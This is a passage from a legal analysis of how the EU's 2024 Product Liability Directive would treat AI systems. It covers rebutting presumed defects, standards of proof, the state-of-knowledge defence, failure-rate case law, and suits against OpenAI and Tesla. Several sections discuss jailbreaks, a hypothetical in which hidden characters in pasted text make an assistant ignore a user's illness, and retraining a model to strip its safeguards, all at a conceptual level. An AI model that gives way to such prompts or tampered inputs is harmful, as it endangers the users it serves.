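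Article 10 does not limit the developer to tests it ran before release. A court probably cannot order the developer to run a new test, but the developer can choose to run one for the trial. The judge would have good reason to treat the result with caution, because the developer would have designed the test knowing what it needed to show. Letting the claimant's expert repeat the test would address much of that concern.

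Another difficulty is how much the developer has to disprove. The court may have presumed that the controller is defective without identifying a particular flaw, and nobody can prove that software is safe in every respect. But the 2024 Directive only compensates damage that a defect caused, so the developer should be able to concentrate on flaws that could have caused this damage. If nobody hacked the controller, a weak password is irrelevant. This helps the developer of the controller more than the developer of the companion chatbot, because months of conversation could contribute to depression in far more ways than a controller could overheat water.

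The evidence must also cover the moment as of which courts judge defectiveness. That is when the product left the manufacturer's control, but a hosted chatbot may never leave it. In the notes to its bill, the German government writes that if the manufacturer still has control when the damage occurs, that is the relevant moment. It adds that a manufacturer able to supply updates has to adapt the product to new safety requirements. The German term, *Obliegenheit*, means that nobody can force the manufacturer to do this, but it bears the legal risk if it doesn't. A developer sued over an injury in 2029 may therefore have to prove that its assistant met the safety expectations of 2029, even if the assistant has hardly changed since 2027.

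Tests cannot settle how much safety the public is entitled to expect. If the developer proves that its assistant gives dangerous advice once in 100,000 conversations about doses, the judge still has to decide whether that is safe enough.

### How certain must the judge be?

The 2024 Directive does not specify what standard of proof a developer must meet to rebut a presumption, which leaves the question to national law. In Germany, section 292 of the Code of Civil Procedure applies to statutory presumptions. According to Jura Online's *Vermutungen und Beweislastregeln*, study material for German law students, the opposing party must then plead and prove the contrary, which reverses the burden of proof. In its example from consumer sales, the law presumes that a fault that appears soon after delivery was already there, and the seller has to prove that it was not. The German federal government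 cites the same section to explain why its bill needs no separate provision on the right to rebut.

German courts require less proof to defeat their own inferences from experience. If one car runs into the back of another, for example, a court will usually infer that the driver behind was careless. He can "shake" that inference, as lawyers put it, by proving facts that make a different course of events a serious possibility, such as that the other car had just swerved into his lane. He does not have to prove that he drove carefully.

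The difference could decide the tenant's case. Suppose the developer proves that the valve was twenty years old and had stuck twice before. That might well weaken an inference that the controller was defective, but it would not rebut a statutory presumption, because the controller could have been defective too. To rebut the presumption, the developer would have to convince the judge that the controller worked properly.

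The excessive difficulty route is harder to classify because the Bundesregierung treats it as a lower standard of proof, not a statutory presumption. If so, section 292 is a poor fit, and evidence that makes a defect unlikely should be enough to defeat the claim. But the notes to the bill cite section 292 for the developer's right to rebut both "presumptions" and "assumptions", and they use "assumptions" for this route. The developer can largely avoid this uncertainty by contesting the likelihood of a defect before the court assumes one.

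In Ireland, the developer would face a lower standard because courts there decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities. It would have to show only that the product was more likely safe than defective. The following table shows who would win on the question of defect if one of the three presumptions in Article 10(2) applied and judges assigned a probability to the product being defective, which they rarely do.

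| Chance of a defect, in the judge's view | Germany, no presumption | Germany, presumption | Ireland, no presumption | Ireland, presumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Claimant | Claimant | Claimant | Claimant |
| 60% | Developer | Claimant | Claimant | Claimant |
| 30% | Developer | Claimant | Developer | Developer |
| 3% | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |

Germany's high standard of proof usually protects defendants, but it protects the claimant once a presumption applies. A developer whose evaluation records reduce the chance of a defect to 30% would win in Ireland and lose in Germany. In Ireland, the presumption changes the outcome only if the judge cannot tell which side is more likely to be right. This will happen more often than the table suggests, because a judge may have very little evidence.

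A developer sued in Germany could object that a right to rebut is worth little if the judge must be practically certain, and that Article 3 prohibits member states from offering different levels of protection. The objection is not very strong, because the Directive expressly accepts national standards of proof for claimants, and Germany would only be holding the developer to the standard that claimants there ordinarily must meet.

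### Another cause

If the court has presumed the defect but not that it caused the damage, the tenant must still prove that the controller scalded her, and the developer can defeat her claim by raising enough doubt about that. If the court has also presumed the causal link, the developer must prove that the defect was not the cause. In Germany, the developer must again convince the judge, so pointing to another possible cause is not enough.

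The other cause must also explain the damage without the defect. Under Article 13, a third party's contribution does not reduce the developer's liability if a defect contributed too. Suppose the valve stuck because the landlord never had it serviced, and the controller then ignored its temperature limit. The developer owes the tenant the full amount, although national law may let it recover part from the landlord. The developer escapes liability only if the water would have been just as hot with a working controller.

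The injured person's own fault, by contrast, can reduce the award or defeat the claim. In recital 55, the European Parliament and Council give the example of someone who negligently fails to install an update that would have prevented the damage. The developer of a hosted chatbot can rarely make this argument because it installs the updates itself.

The Bundesregierung explains that the presumption of causation covers only the link between the defect and the injury, not the link between the injury and the losses that follow. The man with kidney failure might benefit from a presumption that the assistant's advice damaged his kidneys. But if he also claims two years of lost wages, he has to show that the kidney failure kept him from working, and the developer has no presumption to rebut on that point. The government reasons that manufacturers know more than claimants about how their products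 cause injuries, but not about the claimants' later losses.

Safety evaluations seldom reveal another cause, because they show how a system behaves in tests, not what happened in the tenant's flat. The controller's log, the valve or a medical report will usually be more useful.

### The exemptions

The exemptions in Article 11 apply even if the product was defective, but the developer must prove every part of the exemption it relies on. AI developers will rarely be able to use the exemption for defects that result from compliance with the law. The exemptions for defects that arose after release and for defects that nobody could have discovered matter more. The remaining exemptions are narrower, but some could arise in AI cases.

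A manufacturer is not liable if it did not place the product on the market or put it into service. Recital 49 describes this as a case in which someone else caused the product to leave the manufacturing process against the manufacturer's will. If thieves copied an unreleased model and sold it, the developer would have a good argument for this exemption. If an American developer released its model in the United States and another company brought it to Europe, that alone would not exempt the developer. The German federal government changed the wording of its bill to prevent that misunderstanding.

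A company that substantially modifies another manufacturer's product can escape liability if the defect relates to a part that the modification did not affect. This rule suits a machine with separate parts better than an AI model, because further training can change parameters throughout the model. The company that turned a general chatbot into a counsellor would struggle to show that any part was unaffected. But it could put the same questions to the original and modified models. If both fail equally often, the defect probably existed before the modification, although a court might still hold that the exemption does not cover such a defect.

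All the exemptions based on a defect's origin or discoverability are hard to use when the court has only presumed a defect. A developer cannot easily prove when a defect arose, or that nobody could have discovered it, without saying what the defect is. The claimant may have relied on the presumption because nobody could explain the failure. To use these exemptions, the developer will often have to find the explanation itself and admit it in court, at least as an alternative to its main argument that the product was safe.

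### Defects that arise after release

Under Article 11(1)(c), a manufacturer is exempt if it is "probable" that the defect did not exist when the product reached the market. In countries such as Germany, this wording means the manufacturer does not have to convince the judge fully. The defence suits physical goods. If a kettle's cord frays after five years of rough handling, for example, the manufacturer can cite its factory checks to argue that the cord was probably sound when it reached the market.

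A launch-day safety evaluation would be the equivalent for AI. If the medicines assistant answered every question about kidneys correctly in January and began giving dangerous advice after an update in June, the launch report would show that the defect arose later. But Article 11(2) removes this defence for software within the manufacturer's control, so the report would not help the developer. It might help the claimant, by showing that the assistant was safer before the developer changed it.

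The exception can also apply to software from another company. In recital 50, the European Parliament and Council give the example of a smart television that is presented by its manufacturer as including a video application, although the user has to download the application from a third party's website. The television's manufacturer remains liable for defects in the application that arise after the sale. A developer that advertises its assistant as including another company's pharmacy search would probably also be liable for defects in the search that arise after the sale. Under recital 18, however, a manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to prohibit it.

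The defence is most likely to survive for models that people can download and change. Suppose a company sells a downloadable model, a customer retrains it to remove its safeguards and passes it to a friend, and the retrained model injures her. The company could use its launch evaluation to show that the original model reliably refused the dangerous request, so the defect probably arose later. The friend might answer that the company consented to the modification by allowing retraining in its licence. She might also point out that the company can still publish updates, which is one of the definitions of control in Article 4. The company could reply that no update could repair a copy whose safeguards had been deliberately removed. The text does not clearly favour either side.

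Article 11(2) leaves the state-of-knowledge defence available for software. The provision begins "By way of derogation from paragraph 1, point (c)", whereas the state-of-knowledge defence is in point (e). A developer in full control of its software can therefore still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect.

### The state-of-knowledge defence

Under Article 11(1)(e), a developer is exempt from liability if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The wording is close to the 1985 Directive's, so the ruling in *Commission v United Kingdom* remains the best guide to its meaning.

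The dispute was about how the United Kingdom had written the defence into its Consumer Protection Act 1987. Under the Act, the defence depended on whether "a producer of products of the same description" might be expected to have discovered the defect. The European Commission argued that this turned strict liability into liability for negligence, because a producer could escape liability by taking its industry's standard precautions. The European Court of Justice dismissed the case in May 1997 because the Commission had cited no British judgment that misapplied the Act, and the Act required courts to interpret it in line with the Directive.

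Although the Commission lost, the Court agreed with much of its reading of the Directive. A producer is judged against the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of the practices and safety standards in its industry. The producer's actual knowledge does not matter, because the law presumes that it was informed. The European Parliament and Council adopted this test in recital 52 of the new Directive, which refers to "the most advanced level of objective knowledge accessible".

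An AI developer therefore cannot establish the defence by showing that no other company tests for the problem. Suppose an accessible study has found that chatbots give worse medical advice in Maltese than in English. A developer whose assistant harms a user with bad medical advice in Maltese cannot defend itself by proving that its competitors test only in English, or that none of its staff had read the study.

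What counts as accessible is less certain, and the Court left difficult cases to national judges. Hogan Lovells' *The development risks defence* recounts an example from the Advocate General, who advises the Court. He contrasted an American university's study, published in an international English-language journal, with similar research by an academic in Manchuria, published in Chinese in a journal that did not circulate outside the region. The law firm notes that digital search was still at an early stage in 1997. Today, a developer could find and translate the Chinese article within minutes if it were online, so a court should hesitate to call it inaccessible.

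Unpublished results are now the more important example, because AI companies test their own models extensively and do not publish everything they find. If a rival found the same type of defect and kept it secret, its report would probably not count as accessible to anyone else. But a developer could hardly call its own reports inaccessible. An unpublished finding therefore mainly threatens the defence of the company that made it, though publishing it can defeat the defence for the whole industry.

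The defence in Article 11(1)(e) is better read as requiring a developer to prove that the defect remained undiscoverable for as long as the developer controlled the product. The article refers to knowledge when the product reached the market "or" during the period in which it was within the manufacturer's control, so a developer might read this as a choice and rely on the state of knowledge at launch. However, recital 52 mentions only the period of control. The Bundesregierung reaches a similar result by looking at the moment when control ended. It concludes that manufacturers which keep control must follow developments in science and technology and fix defects that become discoverable.

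This could be harsh for the developer of a hosted assistant. If researchers publish a new type of failure on Monday and the assistant injures someone through that failure on Tuesday, the defect was discoverable when the injury happened. The text contains no grace period for fixing it. A court might soften the result by holding that a day-old paper was not yet accessible in practice, but that would be much harder to justify after a month.

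The standard of proof makes the defence even harder. Article 11(1)(e) does not contain the word "probable", so the developer must meet the ordinary national standard. In Germany, the developer would have to convince the judge that nobody with access to the most advanced knowledge could have found the defect.

Experience under the older law suggests that this will rarely work. Wagner knows of no manufacturer that has succeeded with the defence in Germany in 40 years. One reason is that Germany's Federal Court of Justice allows it only for defects of design and instruction, not for manufacturing defects. A study for the European Commission by the Fondazione Rosselli, an Italian research foundation, likewise described the use of the defence in Europe as "still rather limited". The German restriction matters less for hosted AI models, whose failures are mostly design failures, but developers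 would still have to meet the defence's other requirements.

### Do known weaknesses such as jailbreaks rule it out?

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets an AI model to ignore its safeguards. Developers and researchers have known for years that jailbreaks exist, yet users keep finding new ones. How the court describes the defect largely determines whether a developer can use the state-of-knowledge defence in a claim over a new jailbreak.

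The claimant would describe the defect broadly, as safeguards that give way when someone rewords a request cleverly enough. She would argue that everyone in the field knew of this weakness and that the new prompt only demonstrates it again. The developer would describe the defect narrowly, as a failure to resist one particular prompt that nobody had thought of before the accident.

The broad description fits the Directive better because defectiveness is a lack of safety in the product, not a property of the prompt. An English judge reached a similar result in 2001 in *A v National Blood Authority*, holding that a known risk of infected blood fell outside the defence even though nobody could then tell which bags were infected. But a court could make the description too broad. If the common knowledge that AI systems sometimes fail were enough to rule out the defence, no AI developer could ever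 use it, even though the legislature left it open to all manufacturers.

A reasonable test would be whether accessible knowledge pointed to this kind of failure clearly enough that a competent tester would have looked for it. Under that test, the defence would not cover a reworded version of a known jailbreak, but it might cover a failure that works through a mechanism nobody had described. This is an inference from the 1997 ruling, since no court has applied the defence to a jailbreak.

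A similar argument will arise over failures that nobody had noticed but that anyone could have found by testing. If the assistant forgets a user's kidney disease after 300 messages, a tester could discover this with existing knowledge by running a longer conversation. The Court's test concerns the limits of knowledge, and neither Article 11 nor the ruling mentions the cost of applying that knowledge. The developer can fairly answer that the number of possible conversations is practically infinite, and that a defect is not discoverable just because somebody might stumble on it. That answer is more persuasive for a bizarre combination of inputs than for a long conversation, which is an ordinary way to use a chatbot.

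Even if this defence fails, the developer of a jailbroken model can still argue that the public is not entitled to expect perfect resistance to deliberate attacks, or that the injured user was at fault. These arguments concern defectiveness and the user's conduct, so it does not matter that the weakness was well known.

### How one record can help or destroy the defence

Suppose the man with weak kidneys copied the name of his painkiller from a pharmacy's website. The copied text contained hidden formatting characters, which made the assistant ignore what he had written about his kidneys. Nobody had published anything about this effect. The developer has a red-team report in which specialists held 2,000 conversations about kidney disease, some with copied text, and found no dangerous answers.

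The evaluation report supports the defence because it shows that skilled testers using current methods missed the defect. But the developer must also prove that the most advanced accessible knowledge would not have revealed it. For that, the developer would also need an independent expert who has searched the research literature and can explain why existing methods could not have found the defect.

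Now suppose one line of the report instead records that, in conversation 1,412, a tester noticed the assistant "lost" the kidney disease after she pasted in some text, and marked this as a glitch. The defence would almost certainly fail, because somebody discovered the defect with the methods available at the time. The developer cannot rely on the note never having reached a manager, because the test does not depend on what its managers actually knew. Submitting only the favourable pages would also be risky, because the claimant can ask the court to order disclosure of the rest.

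Even a report without that line can cause difficulties if the developer argues both that its assistant was not defective and that any defect was undiscoverable. For the first argument, it will want to show that its tests were powerful enough to find a defect, but for the second it has to show that even the best tests would have missed it. Although the developer may plead the two in the alternative, any expert who praises its tests in support of the first makes the second harder to believe.

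### National opt-outs

Some developers will not have the state-of-knowledge defence, because Article 18 allows member states to exclude it. States can keep existing exclusions if they notify the European Commission by 9 December 2026. Under the 1985 Directive, Finland and Luxembourg excluded the defence for all products. If they keep those rules, an AI developer could be liable there for a defect that nobody could have discovered.

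New exclusions must meet stricter conditions. They can cover only specific categories of products, and must be proportionate and justified by a public interest such as public health. The state must notify the Commission of its proposal and then wait six months, unless the Commission gives its non-binding opinion sooner. A government could therefore try to exclude the defence for a category such as AI systems that give medical advice, but not for products in general.

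Germany's bill keeps an existing exclusion for authorised products that contain genetically modified organisms, if the defect results from genetic engineering. The German government argues that such products could cause harm nobody could foresee during development, and that the people they injure should still receive compensation. A similar argument could apply to AI systems that develop unexpected behaviour. Wagner sees no reason to extend the exclusion to other fields, and argues that a stricter rule could be justified only if it applied to all manufacturers and all kinds of product. Article 18 prevents Germany from introducing a rule that broad.

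## How have courts treated test results and failure rates?

No court has yet applied Article 10 to an AI system, but European judges have often had to decide whether a product that fails only occasionally is defective. The closest cases concern pacemakers, donated blood and artificial hips. They arose under the 1985 Directive, which also defined a defective product as one that lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, so they are a fair guide to how courts may treat failure rates under Article 7 of the 2024 Directive. They are less useful for predicting who would win today, because claimants then had to prove the defect without a presumption, although *Sanofi Pasteur* let judges infer a defect from circumstantial evidence.

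Several of these rulings come from the United Kingdom and do not bind EU courts. EU judges may still find the reasoning useful, because the British judges applied the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which put the 1985 Directive into British law.

### Pacemakers with a raised risk of failure

In July 2005 the company that imported Guidant pacemakers into Germany warned doctors that a seal in some models might gradually decay. The battery could then run down early, and the pacemaker could stop working without warning. About 28,000 of the 78,000 devices sold were still in patients. The company forecast that 0.17% to 0.51% of these would fail during their remaining life, but said the rate could be higher because some failures might have gone unreported. Six months later the manufacturer raised the forecast to 0.31% to 0.88%.

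Two German patients had their pacemakers replaced that autumn, and their health insurer sued for about 8,600 euros. The old pacemakers had been sent for destruction without being examined, so the insurer could not prove that the seal in either one had decayed.

In *Boston Scientific Medizintechnik GmbH gegen AOK Sachsen-Anhalt* (2015) (C-503/13), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled for the insurer. It held that if a group of products such as pacemakers has a potential defect, a court can classify every product in the group as defective, and the claimant does not have to show that the particular device was faulty. The Court reasoned that pacemaker patients are especially vulnerable and can expect an especially high level of safety. It also relied on the products' "abnormal potential for damage", in the English version quoted by Sanchez-Graells in *Don't skip a beat*.

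In *Produkthaftung im Bereich der Medizintechnik* (2015), Germany's Federal Court of Justice then applied the ruling. An expert had found the risk of failure to be 17 to 20 times higher than usual for pacemakers. The company complained that the expert had never said whether the fault lay in the design or the manufacture, but the court held that this did not matter. Shortly before the judgment, the company also argued that its pacemakers were less risky than comparable ones. That might have been a strong defence, but the court could not consider new facts at that stage.

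Much of the insurer's evidence came from the company, whose quality monitoring had found the problem. The Bundesgerichtshof noted that the expert's findings agreed with the company's safety letter. A claimant could use an AI developer's incident log in the same way. If the log shows that one version of the medicines assistant gave dangerous dosing advice 20 times as often as comparable assistants, the claimant has good evidence of a defect even if the overall rate is below 1%.

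The ruling's reach beyond medical devices is less clear. The law firm Hunton objected that the Court's broad wording could apply to any product, and asked whether a 1% chance of a wrong reading should make every thermostat in a product line defective. In *Defective Products* (2015), the barrister West reads the ruling as limited to products that can do great harm to vulnerable users. Recital 30 of the 2024 Directive supports this narrower reading by linking the rule on production series to products with an especially high risk of harm, such as life-sustaining medical devices. AI software that sets insulin doses would easily fit that description, and a companion chatbot marketed to people in a mental health crisis might, but a general chatbot would not.

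### Infected blood

The claimants in the High Court case *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (2001) were 114 people in England and Wales who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Most donated blood was safe, but a few donors carried the virus. Doctors had known since the 1970s that transfusions could transmit an unidentified form of hepatitis, but scientists identified the virus only in 1988, and the blood service began screening for it in September 1991. When most of the claimants received their transfusions, there was no way to tell which bags were infected.

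The blood authorities argued that the public could expect them to take all reasonably available precautions, but could not expect every bag to be clean. Mr Justice Burton disagreed. He held that whether the producer could have avoided the risk was irrelevant, because the 1985 Directive was meant to spare claimants an inquiry into the producer's precautions. (He added that if avoidability did matter, the claimants would still have succeeded, because precautions that would have materially reduced the risk were available.)

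Burton distinguished between standard products, which perform as the producer intended, and non-standard products, which are less safe than the producer intended. He classed infected blood as non-standard. The main question was whether the public accepted that a proportion of the products would be defective. He found that it did not, because there had been no warnings and no material publicity. According to *Memo from Charles Lister to Lord Hunt* (Lister, 2001), a government memo from the day of the judgment, the authorities had argued that the public could not expect clean blood when doctors knew of the risk. Burton considered the doctors' knowledge irrelevant.

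On this approach, an AI developer gains nothing by proving that it used the best available tests and could not remove the last few dangerous answers. It could still argue that the public never accepted infected blood but does accept chatbot mistakes, since most chatbots carry a warning about them. But someone who knows that chatbots get dates wrong has not necessarily accepted that a medicines assistant may ignore the kidney disease he has just described.

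### Hip implants that fail at a normal rate

Failure rates helped the manufacturers in two later British cases about metal hip implants. In the larger case, 312 people sued DePuy, which had introduced its Pinnacle Ultamet implant in 2002. The implant's metal ball moved against a metal liner and shed tiny particles. The claimants said their bodies had reacted badly to the debris and they had needed a second operation.

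In *Gee & Ors v Depuy International Ltd*, the claimants' main argument was that the artificial hip's tendency to shed harmful debris was itself the defect. The judge, Andrews (2018), rejected this because all artificial hips produce debris and eventually wear out, so every one of them would be defective. She also held that the law does not distinguish between standard and non-standard products, which departs from Burton's approach.

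The claimants argued in the alternative that this implant failed too often, so Andrews needed to decide what failure rate the public had to accept in 2002. The British Orthopaedic Association (2018) reports that she put the rate for the existing generation of implants at 10% to 14% within ten years, and held that the public was entitled to expect the new one to do no worse. This benchmark depended on which data were used. In the same judgment, also published as *The Pinnacle Metal on Metal Hips Group Litigation* (2018), Andrews records that two witnesses accepted an overall ten-year rate of 15%, extrapolated from a Swedish report of 2002.

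DePuy won because Andrews could not conclude, on the balance of probabilities, that its implant carried a materially greater risk than the comparable ones. She examined many possible distortions in the data, including the patients' weight and activity, closer monitoring of some implants, and surgeons with unusual results. She also gave little or no weight to several of the claimants' experts because they had behaved like advocates. AI developers could face a similar problem, since the people best qualified to explain an evaluation in court may well be the employees who ran it.

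Andrews also settled a point about timing that matters for AI. The court judges a product by the level of safety the public could expect when it reached the market, but it may use everything learned since then to decide whether the product met that level. A test run in 2029 could therefore show that an AI system was already defective in 2027, or that it was not. (Under the 2024 Directive, the relevant moment can be later if the manufacturer keeps control of the product.)

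The smaller case reached the UK Supreme Court. John Hastings received a metal hip in 2009 and had a further operation on it in 2012, according to the court's case page, *Hastings (Appellant) v Finsbury Orthopaedics Ltd and another (Respondents) (Scotland)*. Crown Office Chambers' *Hastings v Finsbury and Stryker [2022] UKSC 19* (2022) explains that the two sides agreed on the statistical evidence about how often these hips needed replacing. They also agreed that needing a replacement did not by itself prove a defect, because some hips of every type need replacing within ten years. The Supreme Court upheld the lower courts' finding that Hastings had not proved his implant defective.

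The law firm Taylor Wessing (2022) welcomed the judgment as good news for manufacturers because it suggests that courts will not look at a claimant's raw evidence in isolation. In an AI case, the equivalent of that raw evidence would be fifty dangerous answers collected from social media. The developer would ask how many conversations they came from and how often other assistants give such answers. But it would struggle to put the fifty answers in context if it had never measured how often its own assistant gives dangerous answers.

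### A test the product passed

A German case from 2023 shows how a manufacturer's own test results can affect a product liability suit. A woman received an artificial hip in August 2007, and its ceramic liner broke within four years. The liner was 36 millimetres across, a size that lets the joint move further and makes dislocation less likely but requires a thinner liner.

In the Bundesgerichtshof's *Produkthaftung* (2023), the manufacturer's 36-millimetre liners had broken in 0.82% of cases, against 0.2% for liners of all sizes in the same material. The lower court had held that this fourfold difference proved little, because the larger size belonged to a different product group. The fair comparison was with other companies' 36-millimetre liners, but an expert called the data for that comparison wholly inadequate. Before reporting became compulsory, manufacturers had heard of broken liners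 only rarely and inconsistently.

The woman lost. The Bundesgerichtshof accepted that the larger liner's benefits counted in its favour, and that a break did not by itself prove a faulty design, since nobody in 2007 could expect such liners never to break. It also held that the manufacturer had no duty at that time to warn of an increased risk. The liners had passed the burst tests, and the first breaks became known only in 2009.

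The burst tests therefore helped the manufacturer only by supporting its case that there was no serious reason in 2007 to suspect a raised risk. They did not show how often the liners would break in patients, and the court did not treat them as evidence of that. A developer whose red-teaming found no dangerous answers before release is in a similar position, and the result is more useful if no incidents followed.

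The woman had also relied on *Boston Scientific*. The Bundesgerichtshof did not decide whether that ruling covers hip implants, because it would not have helped her anyway. The pacemaker patients had surgery to remove a risk, whereas she had surgery because her liner had already broken. A mere suspicion of a defect, based on other liners, had not caused her injury. The same reasoning would be a serious obstacle for most people injured by AI, who will also be suing over harm that has already happened. The 2024 Directive may help them, because Article 10(3) requires a court to presume the causal link if it finds a product defective because its group fails too often and the claimant's injury is typical of that failure.

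### Why the percentage alone does not decide the case

| Product | Failure figure in evidence | Comparison | Who won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemakers (EU and Germany, 2015) | Forecasts from 0.17% to 0.88% | 17 to 20 times higher than usual | Patients' insurer |
| Donated blood (England, 2001) | A small share of donations | Blood free of infection | Patients |
| Metal hips (England, 2018) | No materially higher rate proved | 10% to 14% within ten years for earlier hips | Manufacturer |
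| Ceramic hip liner (Germany, 2023) | 0.82% | 0.2% for all sizes, with no adequate data on rival liners of the same size | Manufacturer |

Courts have treated pacemakers with a forecast failure rate below 1% as defective, but have held that the public had to accept that at least one in ten artificial hips would need replacing within ten years. The difference makes sense, because a failed pacemaker can kill without warning, while a failed hip usually leads to another operation. If a developer tells a court that its assistant gives dangerous advice in 0.5% of test conversations, the judge therefore also needs to know how bad the advice was, who received it, and how comparable assistants perform.

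Comparing failure rates across competing products is likely to be the hardest part for AI. Joint registries had followed hip patients for years and could supply failure rates for competing implants. Courts have no such registry for chatbots, so they may have to rely on what each developer chose to measure. Developers' figures may also be hard to compare if they used different test questions.

When the data are inadequate, the party with the burden of proof loses. The hip manufacturers won because claimants had to prove a raised risk and could not. If a presumption of defectiveness had applied in *Gee*, DePuy would have had to prove that its implant was safe enough, and the same uncertainty would have counted against it. The hip cases therefore offer developers less protection than they seem to. They help developers most on the excessive difficulty route, where an ordinary failure rate makes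 it harder for the claimant to show that a defect is likely.

### Is a rare harmful answer like a faulty item?

Suppose the medicines assistant gives dangerous advice in one of every 100,000 conversations about doses, and the man with weak kidneys had that conversation. His lawyer would compare the answer to an infected bag of blood, because it differed from the safe answer that the developer intended and that everyone else got. If that is right, the low failure rate is no defence, since the 99,999 safe conversations are no more relevant than the clean bags of blood were.

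The developer would compare its assistant to an artificial hip. Everyone who uses the same version of a hosted model uses the same software, and nothing went wrong in making the man's copy. On this view, all users faced the same small risk, and he was unlucky. If the comparison holds, the failure rate is the most important evidence about the defect, and a careful evaluation could win the case for the developer.

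The developer could challenge the comparison with blood because a bag of blood is a product and an answer probably is not. To avoid the rule that information is not a product, the man has to argue that the defect is in the system that produces the answers. That argument makes it hard for him to treat each answer as a separate item from a production line.

But he does not need to, because a single event can be enough to show that a single product is defective. Andrews gives the example of a fridge that explodes. It plainly lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and the claimant need not explain why it exploded. How long it had worked properly beforehand would not matter.

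But Andrews adds that if a product that was safe enough could also have caused the injury, through a known risk of normal use, the claimant may have to prove that something abnormal raised the risk. The fridge comparison therefore applies only to harm that people would not expect from a sound product.

This distinction is more useful for AI than the one between standard and non-standard products. An agent that deletes a family's photographs without being asked is like the exploding fridge, and its developer gains little by proving that it worked properly in a million other folders. An app that misses one melanoma in twenty is more like the hip, because no screening method, including examination by a doctor, finds every melanoma. Its developer has good reason to present its error rate if comparable apps and doctors do no better.

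The medicines assistant falls between them. People know that chatbots make mistakes, but they may reasonably expect one sold for advice on medicines to take account of an illness they have mentioned. The pacemaker case seems the best guide, because the users are often ill and a mistake can be fatal. A court that followed it would accept only a very low failure rate.

Both sides would then argue about which conversations to count. An overall failure rate of one in 100,000 might be one in fifty among people with kidney disease. The man would say that only those conversations matter. The German hip case gives him some support, since the court did not accept the figure for all sizes in place of the one for the relevant size. The developer could reply that any failure looks common if the group is small enough. A court could reasonably accept a group the developer should have anticipated, such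 as patients with kidney disease, and reject one that the claimant's expert defined only after seeing the results.

The hip comparison also assumes that the remaining risk is unavoidable in a useful product. No known material makes a hip last forever. A developer would have to show something similar about dangerous answers, and it may struggle if a simple filter would have caught the one that injured the man. On Burton's approach, whether such a filter existed would be irrelevant. German courts, however, ask whether a safer design was available and weigh the remaining risks against the product's benefits. No court has yet had to choose between these approaches for an AI system.

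### Safety tests in the suits against OpenAI

Safety testing is already an issue in some American suits over AI products. American law has no equivalent of Article 10, so claimants have to prove a defect without its presumptions. But they have broad rights to obtain the defendant's documents before trial, and a jury usually decides the facts. These cases therefore show more about how lawyers use evaluation records than about how a European court would rule.

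Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their teenage son Adam died by suicide. He had talked to ChatGPT about suicide many times. His parents filed his chat logs as evidence, according to the encyclopaedia article *Raine v. OpenAI*. In the *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint*, they sue for both strict product liability and negligence.

The parents' lawyers rely on OpenAI's own test results. Adam used GPT-4o, and OpenAI later published scores for it in the GPT-5 system card, a report on the newer model's safety tests. According to PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's ChatGPT-assisted death*, the parents allege that GPT-4o identified self-harm content in 100% of tests with a single message but only 73.5% of tests with longer dialogues. They argue that the longer tests better reflect how people use the product. In the complaint, quoted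 in Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, they say that OpenAI designed GPT-4o for "prolonged, multi-turn conversations".

If the scores are accurate, they show that a perfect result can be weak evidence of safety when the test leaves out the conditions in which the harm occurred. If a European developer tried to rebut a presumption of defect with the 100% score, the claimant could easily reply that Adam sent more than one message. Testers often choose difficult examples, so the 73.5% score does not mean that ChatGPT fails in about a quarter of real conversations about self-harm. OpenAI could also ask whether the version tested was the one Adam used, since developers update their models often.

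The parents also cite a result from Adam's own conversations. Tech Policy Press reports their allegation that OpenAI's automated moderation tool gave his last photograph, taken shortly before his death, a score of 0% for self-harm risk. Unlike a failure rate, this result concerns the event itself. A test of the boiler controller with the sensor readings from the evening of the scald would be similar evidence.

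No verdict in the case has been reported. OpenAI published the test scores itself, but no court is known to have found that they prove a defect or that a defect caused Adam's death.

The Raines also allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week so that it could launch GPT-4o sooner. The later *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) repeats the allegation about the single week. The *Madison Askins Complaint* (2026), filed in July over a shooting at Florida State University, alleges that OpenAI had reduced its safety testing in the months before the attack.

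Such accusations fit a negligence claim better than a claim under the 2024 Directive. A short testing period would still weaken a defence under the Directive, because the developer would have fewer results to show and a judge might wonder what longer testing would have found.

### The missing crash data in *Benavides v. Tesla*

The Tesla case has gone further, to a jury verdict. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour, killing Naibel Benavides, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025 the jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it.

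Before the trial, the two sides fought over data from the crash. Tesla repeatedly denied having it, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $200 million in Autopilot crash*. The claimants hired a forensic expert, who recovered the data and showed that Tesla had it all along. Tesla said it had made a mistake and had honestly not thought the data was there. Electrek, a trade site often critical of Tesla, writes that a judge sanctioned the company for withholding crash data.

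The verdict does not establish that Tesla lost because of the missing data. The jury also heard how Tesla had marketed Autopilot, and the size of the award does not show which evidence persuaded the jurors. The data did give the claimants evidence about the crash that they would otherwise have lacked, and it allowed them to question Tesla's account of its own records.

Tesla has appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending, and no later ruling has been reported. The Chamber, a business group that supports Tesla, argues that the verdict would in effect require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation, which also supports Tesla, objects to the jury's $200 million punitive award in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive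 Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), pointing out that the jury found the driver primarily responsible.

On the same facts, Benavides's family would not receive punitive damages under the 2024 Directive, which provides only for compensation. But if Autopilot was defective and helped cause the crash, the driver's share of the blame would not reduce what Tesla owed the family, since he was a third party.

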